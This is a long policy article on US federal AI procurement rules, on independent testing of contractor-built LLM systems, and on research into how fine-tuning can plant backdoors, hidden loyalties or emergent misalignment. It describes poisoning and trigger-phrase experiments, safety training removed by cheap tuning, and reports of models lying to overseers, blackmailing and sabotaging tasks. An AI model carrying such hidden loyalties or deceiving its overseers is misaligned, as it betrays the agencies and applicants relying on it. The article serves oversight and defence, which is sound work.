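The June draft drew more than 75 comments. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI and to the neutrality principles, among other things.

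GSA then issued the clause as a "class deviation", a departure from its own acquisition regulation that works as policy until the agency withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) quotes an agency spokesperson saying that GSA was working to "reduce duplicative compliance burdens" and "improve commercial workability". That statement does not directly address leverage, and GSA said it did not expect to publish a line-by-line account of its changes, so readers have to look for its answer in the text of the clause.

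The final clause replaces the four role definitions with one definition of a subcontractor, a firm that supplies goods or services in connection with the contract and "processes, transmits, or handles Government Data". The prime contractor must pass the clause on to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor AI for a model processing that data, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Nvidia had asked for this approach over the summer, when Bruce Andrews, its head of external affairs, wrote that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

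| | March draft | June draft | In effect from 19 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the clause applies | Contracts for AI capabilities | A language model will process government data, with exceptions for common commercial products and incidental use | The government is buying a product in which a language model is a material feature, and government data goes in or comes out |
| Other firms covered | Any "Service Provider" | Firms in four defined roles | Subcontractors that do AI work and handle government data |
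| The prime contractor's duty towards them | Responsible for their adherence | "Due diligence" in choosing and overseeing them | "Best efforts" to carry out due diligence |
| Partisan or ideological judgments | Must not intentionally encode them in outputs | Must not introduce them through fine-tuning, retrieval, system prompts or other methods | No ban; "reasonable efforts" towards factual, objective answers |
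| Cost of removing the system after termination for cause | Contractor liable, no cap | Capped at a percentage set in each contract | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

"Best efforts" is a duty to try hard. A prime contractor that seriously tried to vet a subcontractor but missed something would have a good argument that it had complied. This standard addresses much of the complaint about leverage, but it also removes some of the responsibility that the March draft had placed on whoever signed.

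Compliance now rests on flow-downs, attestations from subcontractors and a documented record of vetting. In June, a flow-down or an attestation alone could be enough. The record is an improvement because the prime contractor must show that it did some vetting, but the attestations could still be false. The duty to report breaches within 72 hours now covers only material ones. Where compliance depends on how someone configures and deploys the model, the contractor must also supply guidance, documentation and the technical means to comply.

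On an order the size of the FDA's $27.7 million contract with Deloitte, the cap would limit the contractor's liability for removing the system to about $6.9 million. That figure does not measure what a biased system might cost the agency or the rivals it marked down.

Removing the ban on partisan judgments pleased people outside industry too. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, said "Hallelujah" to the near-disappearance of the neutrality principles (Will 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the shorter version left less room for officials to use the clause as a political weapon. These reactions are sound, because an agency that can end a contract over a model's "ideological" answers can push its own views on the supplier.

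But the same edit removed GSA's list of the ways a contractor might slant a system. The definition of an integrator is gone too, and those were the two passages that named prompts, retrieval sources and tuning as the contractor's responsibility. GSA could have kept the list and changed what the clause prohibited, for instance to any undisclosed preference for a person, company or party.

The executive order still binds agencies, and under the October clause they can still ask for documentation and testing methods tied to the unbiased AI principles. GSA has promised a formal rulemaking with another comment period, so the wording may change again. It had given no dates by early October.

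### What falls outside

The clause does not apply when a contractor uses a language model only in its internal systems. Suppose an agency hires a consulting firm to assess its grant programme, and the firm's staff draft the assessment with a chatbot. The clause would not cover the chatbot because the agency is buying a report, even though a slanted model could shape a report as easily as a score. The Coalition had asked for this exclusion, arguing that the clause's licences, data rules and flow-downs were out of proportion to the risk. That argument is fair when the model is used for spelling and formatting, but less convincing when it does the analysis.

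GSA's rules also apply only to GSA's contracts. The law firm Alston & Bird lists the intended contracts as the Federal Supply Schedule, governmentwide acquisition contracts and OASIS+, a set of contracts for professional services. Many agencies buy through these, but an agency that runs its own procurement is not covered unless its contracting officer writes in a similar clause. For contracts signed before GSA's clause took effect, the contracting officer decides whether to add it, so a system bought in 2025 may never be covered.

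The prime contractor need not pass on the clause's foreign-control terms for an open model if its architecture, weights, code and datasets are all public. Models with public weights but without the training code and data do not get this exception. That seems sensible, since an auditor can learn little from weights alone about how a model came to behave as it does. The exception does not solve the problem the Professional Services Council raised, but the new definition of a subcontractor may, because it excludes developers that post weights online and never handle the agency's data.

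### The grant-review assistant under the October clause

Suppose the agency bought the assistant through a GSA contract in November 2026. The clause applies because the language model is the main feature of the product and grant applications go into it. The prime contractor wrote the system prompt and the agent scaffold, so it answers for them directly. The cloud host runs the model and processes every application, so the clause should flow down to it. The clause should also flow down to the index subcontractor, which works with old applications and award records.

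The tuning subcontractor does AI development and handles the agency's past reviews, so it too is probably covered. The prime contractor puts the terms into the subcontract, obtains a signed attestation and keeps a record of its vetting. Suppose a subcontractor employee slips doctored reviews into the training examples so that the code phrase adds half a point. The manager who signs the attestation doesn't know about this, so the attestation is sincere, and the flow-down terms and vetting record are still in order.

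As *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* describes it, this procedure does not require anyone to examine the training examples or run the adapter on test applications. A careful prime contractor might do both while overseeing its subcontractor, and a demanding contracting officer might insist on it. Another prime contractor could check only the subcontractor's references, ownership and security certificates, and believe it had made its best efforts.

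With a small change to the facts, the clause would no longer cover the subcontractor. If the agency withheld its past reviews for privacy reasons, the subcontractor could write invented reviews in the agency's style, train the adapter on those and deliver the file without ever processing, transmitting or handling government data. On a plain reading of the definition, it would not be a subcontractor for the purposes of the clause, and the prime contractor would not have to pass on any of the clause's terms. Yet it would have the same influence over every draft score. A programmer who writes the ranking code for the index but leaves someone else to load the documents would be in the same position.

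Handling data is a reasonable test for a clause about protecting data, but a firm can change a model's behaviour without handling that data. The roles in the June draft were clumsy and included developers that contractors could not control, but they were based on what each firm did to the system. The draft would therefore have covered the tuning firm whether its examples were real or invented.

The developer may not be covered either. In the example, its model runs on the cloud host's servers, so if no agency text reaches the developer, it does not handle government data. The prime contractor is then free of the duty it said it could not perform, and the agency has to obtain a promise about the base model some other way.

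### Whether any term reaches a loyalty to a private company

Even the June ban would have missed the biotechnology company, because marking up its applications is neither partisan nor ideological. The ban might have covered loyalty to a party or a movement, but usually not loyalty to a firm, an executive or a wealthy individual.

In June, GSA asked commenters whether the clause dealt with changes to a model that "could covertly affect Government Data, outputs, or decisions" while the contracting entity stayed the same. This describes well what a disloyal subcontractor would do, but GSA asked the question only in relation to foreign ownership and control, and the Coalition responded by asking about foreign contributors to open-source models. An American subcontractor secretly helping an American company would pass every test of foreign control.

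The closest match in the drafts was an item in the list of documents the government could request. In both March and June, GSA listed "known biases", giving as examples commercial and personal considerations, endorsements and "fraudulent/corrupt interests". This describes a private loyalty, but it is a disclosure term that depends on the contractor knowing of the bias, having a document about it and handing that document over when asked. Neither *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* nor Will mentions whether the item was still included in October.

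The October clause's rule on factual answers might apply. It requires the contractor to use reasonable efforts to design, train and configure the model to "prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" when a user asks for facts or analysis. A score with half a point added for a code phrase is not objective, and an agency that found the code phrase could make a strong case against whoever put it there. The case is weaker against a prime contractor whose subcontractor deceived it, because the prime contractor may have made reasonable efforts. The rule would be even harder to apply to the broadest version of the loyalty, which has no code phrase and no fixed action, because every sentence in a slanted draft may be accurate.

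The data rules don't solve the problem either. In the March draft, GSA forbade contractors to use government data to inform their own marketing, sales or business decisions, which would stop a subcontractor from mining rival applications for a client. But the half point requires no such misuse, since the scores can come out wrong even if all the data stays where it belongs. The person responsible might well be guilty of fraud whatever the clause contained, but a prosecutor would first have to learn what had happened.

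The government can also run its own tests. The October clause allows automated assessments for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told Will that she did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant, and the wording is fairly criticised as vague. For detecting a private loyalty, the useful words are "other factors determined by the Government". An agency could decide that favouritism towards applicants is a factor, feed the assistant pairs of applications that differ only in the company's name, and compare the scores. If it disliked the results, the October clause would let it suspend use of the system at once.

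How much such a test covers may depend on what the clause allows the government to test. In March GSA claimed the right to test the AI system as deployed and configured for its users, while the October wording that Will quotes refers to assessments of "the LLM". If a contractor could limit the tests to the model and its adapter, the tests would miss a preference hidden in the system prompt or the document index. The clause also allows the government to test but doesn't require any agency to do so, and an agency that never tests has only its contractors' paperwork to rely on.

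## The case for independent testing of the delivered system

An agency that wants more evidence than its contractors' paperwork can test the finished system, set up as its staff will use it. The argument for independent testing is that the agency learns little from any other test, and that the firms that built the system should not run this one.

Testing the whole system matters because layers that are harmless separately can be slanted together. Suppose, in the grant example, that the index subcontractor tags some old awards as "priority" documents, and that most of those awards went to the favoured biotechnology company. The prime contractor's system prompt instructs the model to give priority documents extra weight. A reviewer who examined the prompt and the index separately would find a sensible instruction and an odd label, but would miss the company's advantage, which appears only when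 the two run together.

Keeping builders out of the testing addresses Hickok's concern about vendors evaluating themselves. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or buy from vendors they choose. That complaint is about AI companies in general, but a subcontractor that fine-tunes a model has the same reasons to test its own work leniently.

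The independent tester could be the agency, a government technical body, or a body outside the executive branch. The last option matters if the person who wants the loyalty is a government official.

### What agencies must already test

Some testing is already compulsory. The Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually called M-25-21, gave agencies until April 2026 to put minimum safeguards around "high-impact" AI or stop using it. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Such decisions include those about access to credit, employment and government programmes.

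Before deploying such a system, the agency must test it in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes. It must also write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, data, costs and likely effects on the public. An agency reviewer who did not help develop the system checks the assessment for gaps, and an official signs to accept the risk. After deployment, the agency must keep testing where feasible, with periodic human review, and its monitoring must be able to detect changes to the system.

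The agency must also reassess the system after a "significant modification", meaning a change that makes earlier evaluations misleading. A contractor's new adapter or rewritten system prompt could meet that definition, but the agency has to learn of the change before it can reassess the system.

The larger weakness is in the rule on access. An agency that cannot get the code, model or data has to test by querying the service and studying the outputs, or by giving the vendor test data and receiving the results. With the second method, the contractor runs the test and sees the questions. If the agency sent 200 trial applications to the prime contractor, it would get back 200 scores and have to trust that the delivered system had produced them.

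It is also uncertain whether the grant assistant would count as high-impact. The agency could argue that its reviewers make the decisions and the draft score is only an aid. OMB partly anticipates this argument by saying that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. If reviewers almost never change a draft score, the score is in practice a principal basis for the decision. OMB does not name research grants among the uses it presumes to be high-impact, although "critical federal services, processes, and benefits" might include them.

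Even a high-impact system might pass without anyone checking whether it favours a company. The risks OMB lists include inaccurate output, discrimination on protected grounds and deliberate manipulation of an AI into misclassifying an input. The last is closest to a planted loyalty, but agencies do not have to run any particular test for it.

The memorandum does not cover national security systems, and it exempts intelligence agencies from its testing rules. It would therefore mostly not have applied to Claude's work on classified networks through Palantir. It also exempts small, time-limited pilots if the agency's chief AI officer approves them. That officer can waive a requirement that would raise overall risk or seriously impede critical operations, but must report the waiver to OMB and publish a summary.

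### What government testers have published

The obvious technical body for this testing is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, formerly CAISI), a small centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its published work is about base models. In 2026, for instance, it and its British counterpart, UK AISI, assessed the hacking abilities of Kimi K3 and found that the model trailed the leading closed American models.

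DualChem, the centre's first benchmark with the company Scale AI, has the same focus. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale ran it on about 30 frontier models. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached roughly 67%. The models also answered most of the questions they had flagged themselves as possibly dangerous.

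An integrator can change that last result without modifying the model. A strict guardrail would block many of those answers, and a permissive system prompt might produce more of them. So even for the subject it covers, a DualChem score is only a rough guide to how the chemistry assistant an agency receives will behave.

Other federal testing plans have the same emphasis. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a programme that grades models' performance in selected areas. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) reports that a June executive order asks developers to give the government up to 30 days with a frontier model before release. The White House finished a voluntary testing framework for frontier models in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing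 AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

The most promising exception is an agreement from March 2026. In NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), the centre agreed to help evaluate AI "within real-world user workflows" on USAi, a platform that GSA runs for other agencies. It also promised guidelines for testing before deployment and tools for measuring performance afterwards. GSA added that the two would produce checklists for agencies to use on their own systems. This is close to testing the delivered system, but the announcements describe plans rather than findings, and an assistant that a contractor built outside USAi would benefit only from the guidance.

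The centre's work has become harder to follow. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, relayed claims that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing reports on leading models' capabilities. In November an Associated Press story on ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), confirmed that the centre had stopped publishing its research and said members of Congress had been asking why since August. If the centre's staff have examined an integrator's configuration since publication stopped, the public may not hear of it.

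Defence test offices have an advantage here because they start from the whole system. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook for testing during development, recommends involving testers early because developers keep refining a model. Testers then have to keep checking that the system in the field still meets its operational goals. DOT&E, the office responsible for operational testing, describes its mission in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) as "timely, rigorous, and independent evaluations of warfighting systems". Such an evaluation would, at least in principle, cover a contractor's prompt or adapter as part of the system.

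In autumn 2024 the Pentagon's AI office and military health officials had more than 200 clinicians and health analysts, as potential users, look for faults in three popular language models, according to the Defense Health Agency's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025). The participants recorded over 800 possible biases and vulnerabilities. Defense One's *800-plus 'potential vulnerabilities and biases' may afflict AI-infused medical services* (2025) adds that Humane Intelligence, a non-profit, ran the exercise, which covered two proposed uses, summarising clinical notes and powering an advisory chatbot.

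Like this exercise, an agency's tests could use realistic tasks and testers who are independent of the developers. But the exercise compared models for proposed uses rather than checking a contractor's finished product. The figure of 800 is also hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts the participants made or how serious each finding was.

The British government has tested an assembled system, a chatbot that answers questions about government information. Before a pilot in November 2024, the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat* (2024) described internal tests for jailbreaking, in which users trick a model into producing harmful or inappropriate output. The team responsible for the product ran the tests, working with specialists from elsewhere in government, including the AI Safety Institute (the earlier name of UK AISI). The team had strengthened the chatbot's guardrails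 after earlier tests, but it published no success rates.

No public account appears to give the design and results of a US government test of a model that a contractor had fine-tuned, or of a test of whom a contractor's complete system favours. Classified or unpublished tests may exist, but an agency buying the grant assistant could not learn from them.

### Treating a deployed model as an insider

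*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a memorandum mostly by staff of the safety lab Apollo Research, argues that agencies and contractors should treat the models they deploy as possible insider threats. American security policy defines an insider as someone with authorised access who could use it to harm the country, "wittingly or unwittingly". The memorandum argues that AI models now meet both parts of this definition, access and harmful action.

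There is strong evidence that AI models have access to sensitive Defense Department systems and data. Models run on the Pentagon's classified networks. Its general AI platform, GenAI.mil, has reached 1.3 million users, who can build agents that work with the department's most sensitive unclassified data. The memorandum also cites an Anthropic announcement that reports fine-tuning on Defense Department data. Public evidence of fine-tuning for a government customer is rare, though this example comes from a developer rather than a contractor.

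The evidence on harmful action comes mainly from experiments, in which models have leaked information, attempted blackmail, sabotaged tasks and lied to the people overseeing them. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that a model that misbehaves in an artificial test may not do so in real use. They think the possibility that it will is serious enough to prepare for, especially since most insider-threat policies refer only to "a person" or "personnel" and may not cover models.

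They recommend testing each model adversarially under the conditions of its particular use, monitoring it continuously so that someone can block a harmful action, and adding controls that limit the damage if the tests and monitoring fail. An agency should also keep checking a model's reliability for as long as it uses the model, rather than relying on a single finding at the time of purchase.

The argument from access concerns models that pursue goals nobody intended, but it applies just as well to models with a secret loyalty. It may be stronger for contractors' layers. Two of the human insiders in the memorandum, Edward Snowden and Harold Martin, were government contractors, and existing programmes cover cleared contractor staff. An employee of the tuning subcontractor might need a background check to read the agency's past reviews, but the adapter that employee trains would need no equivalent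 check.

The memorandum goes too far in calling the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. A tester can run a grant application through a copy of the assistant a thousand times, changing one word each time, which nobody can do with a human analyst. Testing the delivered system is therefore more attractive than the comparison with personnel vetting suggests.

### A tester outside the executive branch

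An agency has good reason to find out whether its assistant favours a company that no official has an interest in helping. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that the executive branch has "every incentive to catch" a model that favours an AI company or another outsider, and that the centre at NIST, the National Security Agency and agencies' own testers should look for such models. These checks are harder to rely on when the model favours the executive branch itself, or someone in it, because everyone in a position to check works there.

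The Foundation adds that the executive can influence developers by awarding contracts, licensing exports of AI chips, bringing antitrust cases and deciding which products are secure enough for agencies to buy. It doesn't need to give orders, because companies that depend on an official's approval learn to guess what the official wants.

The Foundation cites as precedent the Biden White House's pressure on social media companies to remove posts about the pandemic. Two lower courts thought the pressure was probably unconstitutional. The Supreme Court reversed them because the plaintiffs lacked standing, without deciding whether the pressure was lawful. The episode shows that officials have pressured private firms over content, but it is weaker evidence that they would try to plant a hidden preference in a model, which would be a more serious abuse and easier to prove if anyone found it.

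Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others told the AP that closeness to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money, which could happen even if the critics are right.

The Foundation wants Congress to create an evaluator in the Government Accountability Office, which answers to Congress, or in a new body with similar protection. The evaluator would have a legal right to test models used in government, and would report its results to Congress and publish them where possible. In an earlier version of the argument, Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman suggested reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, a congressional advisory body that lost its funding in 1995.

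In the meantime, the Foundation suggests that outside researchers audit commercial models, because congressional offices use largely the same products as the public. This would be useful for a chatbot that anyone can buy, but it does not work for contractors' layers, because a researcher cannot subscribe to the grant-review assistant. Any law based on the proposal would also have to cover complete systems, not just models, and require contractors to give the evaluator access to them.

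Applied to contractors, the Foundation's argument suggests that in-house testing is most credible when a subcontractor has acted alone. The agency is then the victim, and its testers can report the problem without accusing anyone they work for. If the prime contractor is responsible, the agency is still the victim, but the official who chose that firm may be embarrassed and slow to ask for a second test.

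In-house testing is least credible when an agency official ordered the layer being tested. Suppose the head of the grant programme wants to steer more money to a friend's company and asks the prime contractor to adjust the system prompt. A small integrator that depends on the agency for most of its income would find this harder to refuse than a frontier developer would. M-25-21 requires the impact assessment's reviewer to be someone who did not help develop the system, but that reviewer still works for the agency. The programme head might even be the official who signs to accept the risk.

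An outside evaluator would also have blind spots. One that answers to Congress may be reluctant to look for a preference that helps a powerful committee chair's donors. The Foundation does not discuss this problem, but it is a reason to give more than one tester access rather than leave all the testing to the executive.

### Cost, skills and the number of systems

The main practical objection is that there are far more deployments than base models, which is also the reasoning behind the case for auditing developers. CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. If a thorough audit of one deployment cost $250,000, a figure chosen only for illustration, CAISSI's entire annual budget would pay for 40 audits.

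Some useful tests are much cheaper, including the comparison of paired applications under different company names. Suppose the difference between the two scores in a pair has a standard deviation of one point. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average advantage of half a point, at the usual 5% significance level, testers need

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 / 0.5)² ≈ 32 pairs.

If testers have no particular company in mind and check 500, they need a stricter standard to avoid false alarms. Dividing the 5% significance level among 500 companies raises the critical value from 1.96 to about 3.89, which means 90 pairs per company and 90,000 draft scores in all. At ten cents a draft, that would cost $9,000, which is affordable for a system that influences millions of dollars in grants. The test would miss a preference that needs a code phrase unless the testers happened to include the phrase.

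The shortage of people who can design such tests and investigate the results is harder to fix. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to the Trump administration, says in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* that the government lacked the staff, mandate and technical capacity to foresee major AI trends. It recommends giving the centre at NIST more money and protecting it from political turnover. The centre's director was out within days of being hired in April 2026, the next one resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. A congressional evaluator would have to recruit from the same small pool of specialists.

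More staff would not make testing complete. The Department of Defense warns that small changes in input can cause chaotic changes in a machine-learning system's behaviour, and that no theory lets testers reliably predict behaviour between the cases they have tried. This applies to base models as much as to assembled systems, so it is a reason to make modest claims after any test rather than to test only the base model.

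The usual reply to the objection about numbers is to test according to the stakes. OMB already asks agencies to match their safeguards to the expected risk and to streamline approvals for closely related uses with similar risks. GSA hopes that shared methods will keep agencies from duplicating work. A tiered scheme might look like this:

| Stakes | Example | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Low | An assistant that formats internal documents | A shared checklist, plus existing results for the base model |
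| Medium | The grant-review assistant | Agency testers run paired applications on the delivered system, and repeat them after significant changes |
| High | A system that recommends military targets or whom to detain | Testers independent of the agency examine every layer, with continuous monitoring afterwards |

Tiers make the workload manageable, but any measure of a system's stakes has to include how many people use it. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that ordinary drafting and research shape what decision-makers read, and that small biases matter more when many offices rely on the same model. A summarising tool that a whole department uses could deserve more scrutiny than a specialised system with six users.

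It also matters who assigns the tier, because an official who had ordered a slanted layer could call the system low-risk and avoid most of the testing. If an outside evaluator fully tested even a few randomly chosen low-tier systems each year, the official could no longer count on a low rating to avoid scrutiny.

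## Can a contractor's fine-tuning change whom a model serves?

The low tier in that scheme reuses existing results for the base model, and the case for concentrating on developers also depends on reusing them. This works only if a clean result still holds after a contractor has fine-tuned the model, and in experiments it often hasn't. Fine-tuning has undone safety training, produced hostile answers on subjects far from the training data, and made models loyal to a chosen politician. The evidence for the loyalty is the most limited, since it comes from open-weight models with at most 32 billion parameters.

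### Why a small dataset can change so much

Fine-tuning a model to review grants can also change how it handles other tasks, because the model uses the altered weights or adapter for every answer. The training program measures only how closely outputs match the good answers in the dataset, so other changes go unnoticed unless somebody tests for them.

A model can also learn different things from the same examples. Suppose some of the tuning subcontractor's examples score the biotechnology company half a point too high. The model could fit them by favouring that company, favouring biotechnology in general, or scoring all companies more generously. Which it learns depends largely on the rest of the dataset. If similar companies have ordinary scores there, favouring the one company fits the data best and the change stays narrow.

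Broad changes are harder to explain. One proposal, set out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), is that the model infers what kind of author would write the examples. Skilful but harmful code suggests a malicious author, and the model applies that picture to every subject. The paper identifies a pattern of internal activity that exists before fine-tuning, and reports that suppressing it throughout training cut broad misbehaviour from 27.7% to zero. This supports the proposal but doesn't settle the matter. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the rival explanations rest on different models, data and training set-ups, so nobody can yet test them against each other.

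Ordinary task scores may miss either kind of change. Test questions are unlikely to contain a backdoor's code phrase, and a preference that needs no code phrase can have little effect on an average score. If the favoured company submits 10 of 2,000 applications and gains half a point on each, the average score across all applications rises by 0.0025 points.

### Accidental damage

Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, was the first thing researchers saw fine-tuning undo. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo and tested them on 330 prohibited instructions. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten openly harmful examples cost less than $0.20 through OpenAI's service and made the model comply with nearly any harmful request. Fine-tuning on common datasets with no harmful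 purpose also weakened refusals, but less.

Later work has confirmed the accidental effect and shown how much it varies. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that tuning on school mathematics problems substantially weakened safety in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, while a protective training method preserved most of the models' safety. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary harmless data did comparatively modest damage in three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, but that another dataset, also free of harmful content, did far more. The effect of a training file is therefore hard to judge from how harmful its contents look.

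Part of the reason may be that safety training is shallow. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews research that found its effects concentrated in the first few words of an answer and in a small share of the weights. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that harmless tuning disrupts the mechanism that produces refusals, which would also explain why the damage is reversible.

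An honest contractor can unknowingly invalidate a developer's safety results by fine-tuning a model so that it refuses less often, though this does not change whom the model serves.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts an accident that came to light in 2025. Betley's team had tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in some conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions picked afterwards for their interesting answers, and about 6% of the time on the 48 questions the team had registered in advance.

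Those rates come from *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), which repeated the work with GPT-4o and 12 open models, tuning the open ones on 5,400 code examples. GPT-4o misbehaved again, but only two of the open models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters), did so consistently. The misbehaviour usually appeared late, after the model had learned most of the coding task. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping training early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the task performance.

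Schreiber and Goldstein give the example of a defence ministry that tunes a model to refuse less often and ends up with one that deceives its users. They didn't test that case. Their main result is fairly reassuring for a careful contractor who knows what to look for, but a closed tuning service may not provide intermediate versions of the model. None were available for GPT-4o, where a much lower learning rate (smaller adjustments at each step) removed 76.5% of the misbehaviour and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

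Here too, the model acts against its users without helping anyone in particular. An agency might reasonably end the contract, but it would be wrong to conclude that the contractor had a client it wanted to favour.

### Changes that standard tests miss

The insecure-code experiment used a dataset of only bad examples. A contractor's dataset would more likely mix good and bad examples, and such mixtures are harder to test for.

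Dubiński and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a set of recipes in which the only poisonous ones were for fish. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the usual test questions and matched the untuned model on a standard truthfulness test. But it did give misaligned answers when the same questions mentioned the sea or fishing. For example, it gave them 8.7% of the time when asked what to do about boredom on a fishing trip, and 0% of the time when asked about a road trip.

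They found a larger gap with insecure code. When the training data was 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations, both models passed the usual questions almost perfectly. But when the prompt told the model to put its answer in a code template, the misalignment rate was 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1. Tuning on 10,000 good examples afterwards did not fully remove the problem. Presenting the insecure code as teaching material, which had seemed to prevent misalignment in the original study, also left GPT-4.1 misaligned when a prompt resembled the training data.

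This gives an agency a practical reason to test with real grant applications in their real format. The grant assistant could pass a general safety test because none of the test's questions looks like a grant review.

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports the most awkward result for anyone checking training data. The researchers tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 lists of numbers written by another copy of the model, which had been instructed to answer in German. The lists contained no German, and every request used to generate them mentioned the name Michael. The tuned model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists from requests without that name, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never in response to the comparison prompts.

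Their explanation is a regression model, and a simplified version shows the idea. Let u be how strongly the model links the hidden trait with the task, and v how strongly it links the trait with the name. Suppose the task counts three times as much as the name because it is more prominent. Fitting the poisoned examples then requires

3u + v = 1.

Many pairs of values satisfy this. Training tends to produce small changes, and the pair with the smallest u² + v² is u = 0.3 and v = 0.1, so the name has little effect on its own. Adding clean examples, which have the same task but neither the name nor the trait, requires 3u = 0. Then u = 0 and v = 1, so the name produces the whole effect.

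The same thing happened with visible data. After training on 600 examples with outdated bird names, Qwen3-8B rarely answered in a nineteenth-century manner. Adding 20,000 examples with current names made it do so in 71.9% of its answers to "Michael". The effect on misbehaviour was smaller. When the researchers mixed clean data with examples of cheating on tasks, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 6.7% to 15.7%, but only under the instruction that had accompanied the cheating.

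If a checker trains a test model on only the suspicious examples, it may behave normally, so the checker would have to use the whole dataset. Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026) quotes researchers who trained a model only on the benevolent goals of the good Terminator from the second film. When they told the model the year was 1984, when the first film came out, it adopted the villain's goals. They concluded that filtering out suspicious data may not prevent such effects.

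### Traits in harmless-looking data

The German experiment builds on a 2025 finding by Cloud and colleagues called subliminal learning. They instructed a model to love a particular animal and had it write lists of numbers. A second model fine-tuned on those lists sometimes came to prefer the same animal. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that Cloud's team found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

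Nief and colleagues think the effect is fragile. In Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B, it depended on the size of the adapter and disappeared when they tuned all the weights instead. It also depended on the system prompt. In one case, Qwen named the wolf as its favourite animal in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% for the untuned model. They found no effect in Llama 3.1, and could not examine the GPT results in the same way because OpenAI doesn't publish its tuning method.

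This makes subliminal learning a poor tool for an attacker who doesn't control how people will use the model. But contractors commonly use adapters, and the prime contractor can give the tuning subcontractor the system prompt that the finished assistant will use. So the conditions that the effect depends on, which make it fragile in general, could be quite stable in a government system.

If a subcontractor used another firm's model to write its invented reviews, one of that model's biases, such as a fondness for wolves, might pass into the grant assistant without anyone intending it. The agency would need emails, contracts or witnesses to distinguish that accident from a planted loyalty.

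### Deliberate backdoors and loyalties

The 250-document experiment that Banerjee and Aarne cite comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). It mainly concerned a developer's original training, and the hidden behaviour was only to print gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents.

Their smaller tests of fine-tuning are more relevant to contractors. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo a backdoor that made them comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. For Llama, raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the dataset. The poisoned model also did about as well on standard benchmarks as one tuned only on clean data. An agency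 therefore gets little assurance from supplying a very large number of honest reviews.

More complicated behaviour seems to need more poisoned training data. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tried to make a 4-billion-parameter model misbehave while acting as an agent. At the lowest poisoning rates, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts.

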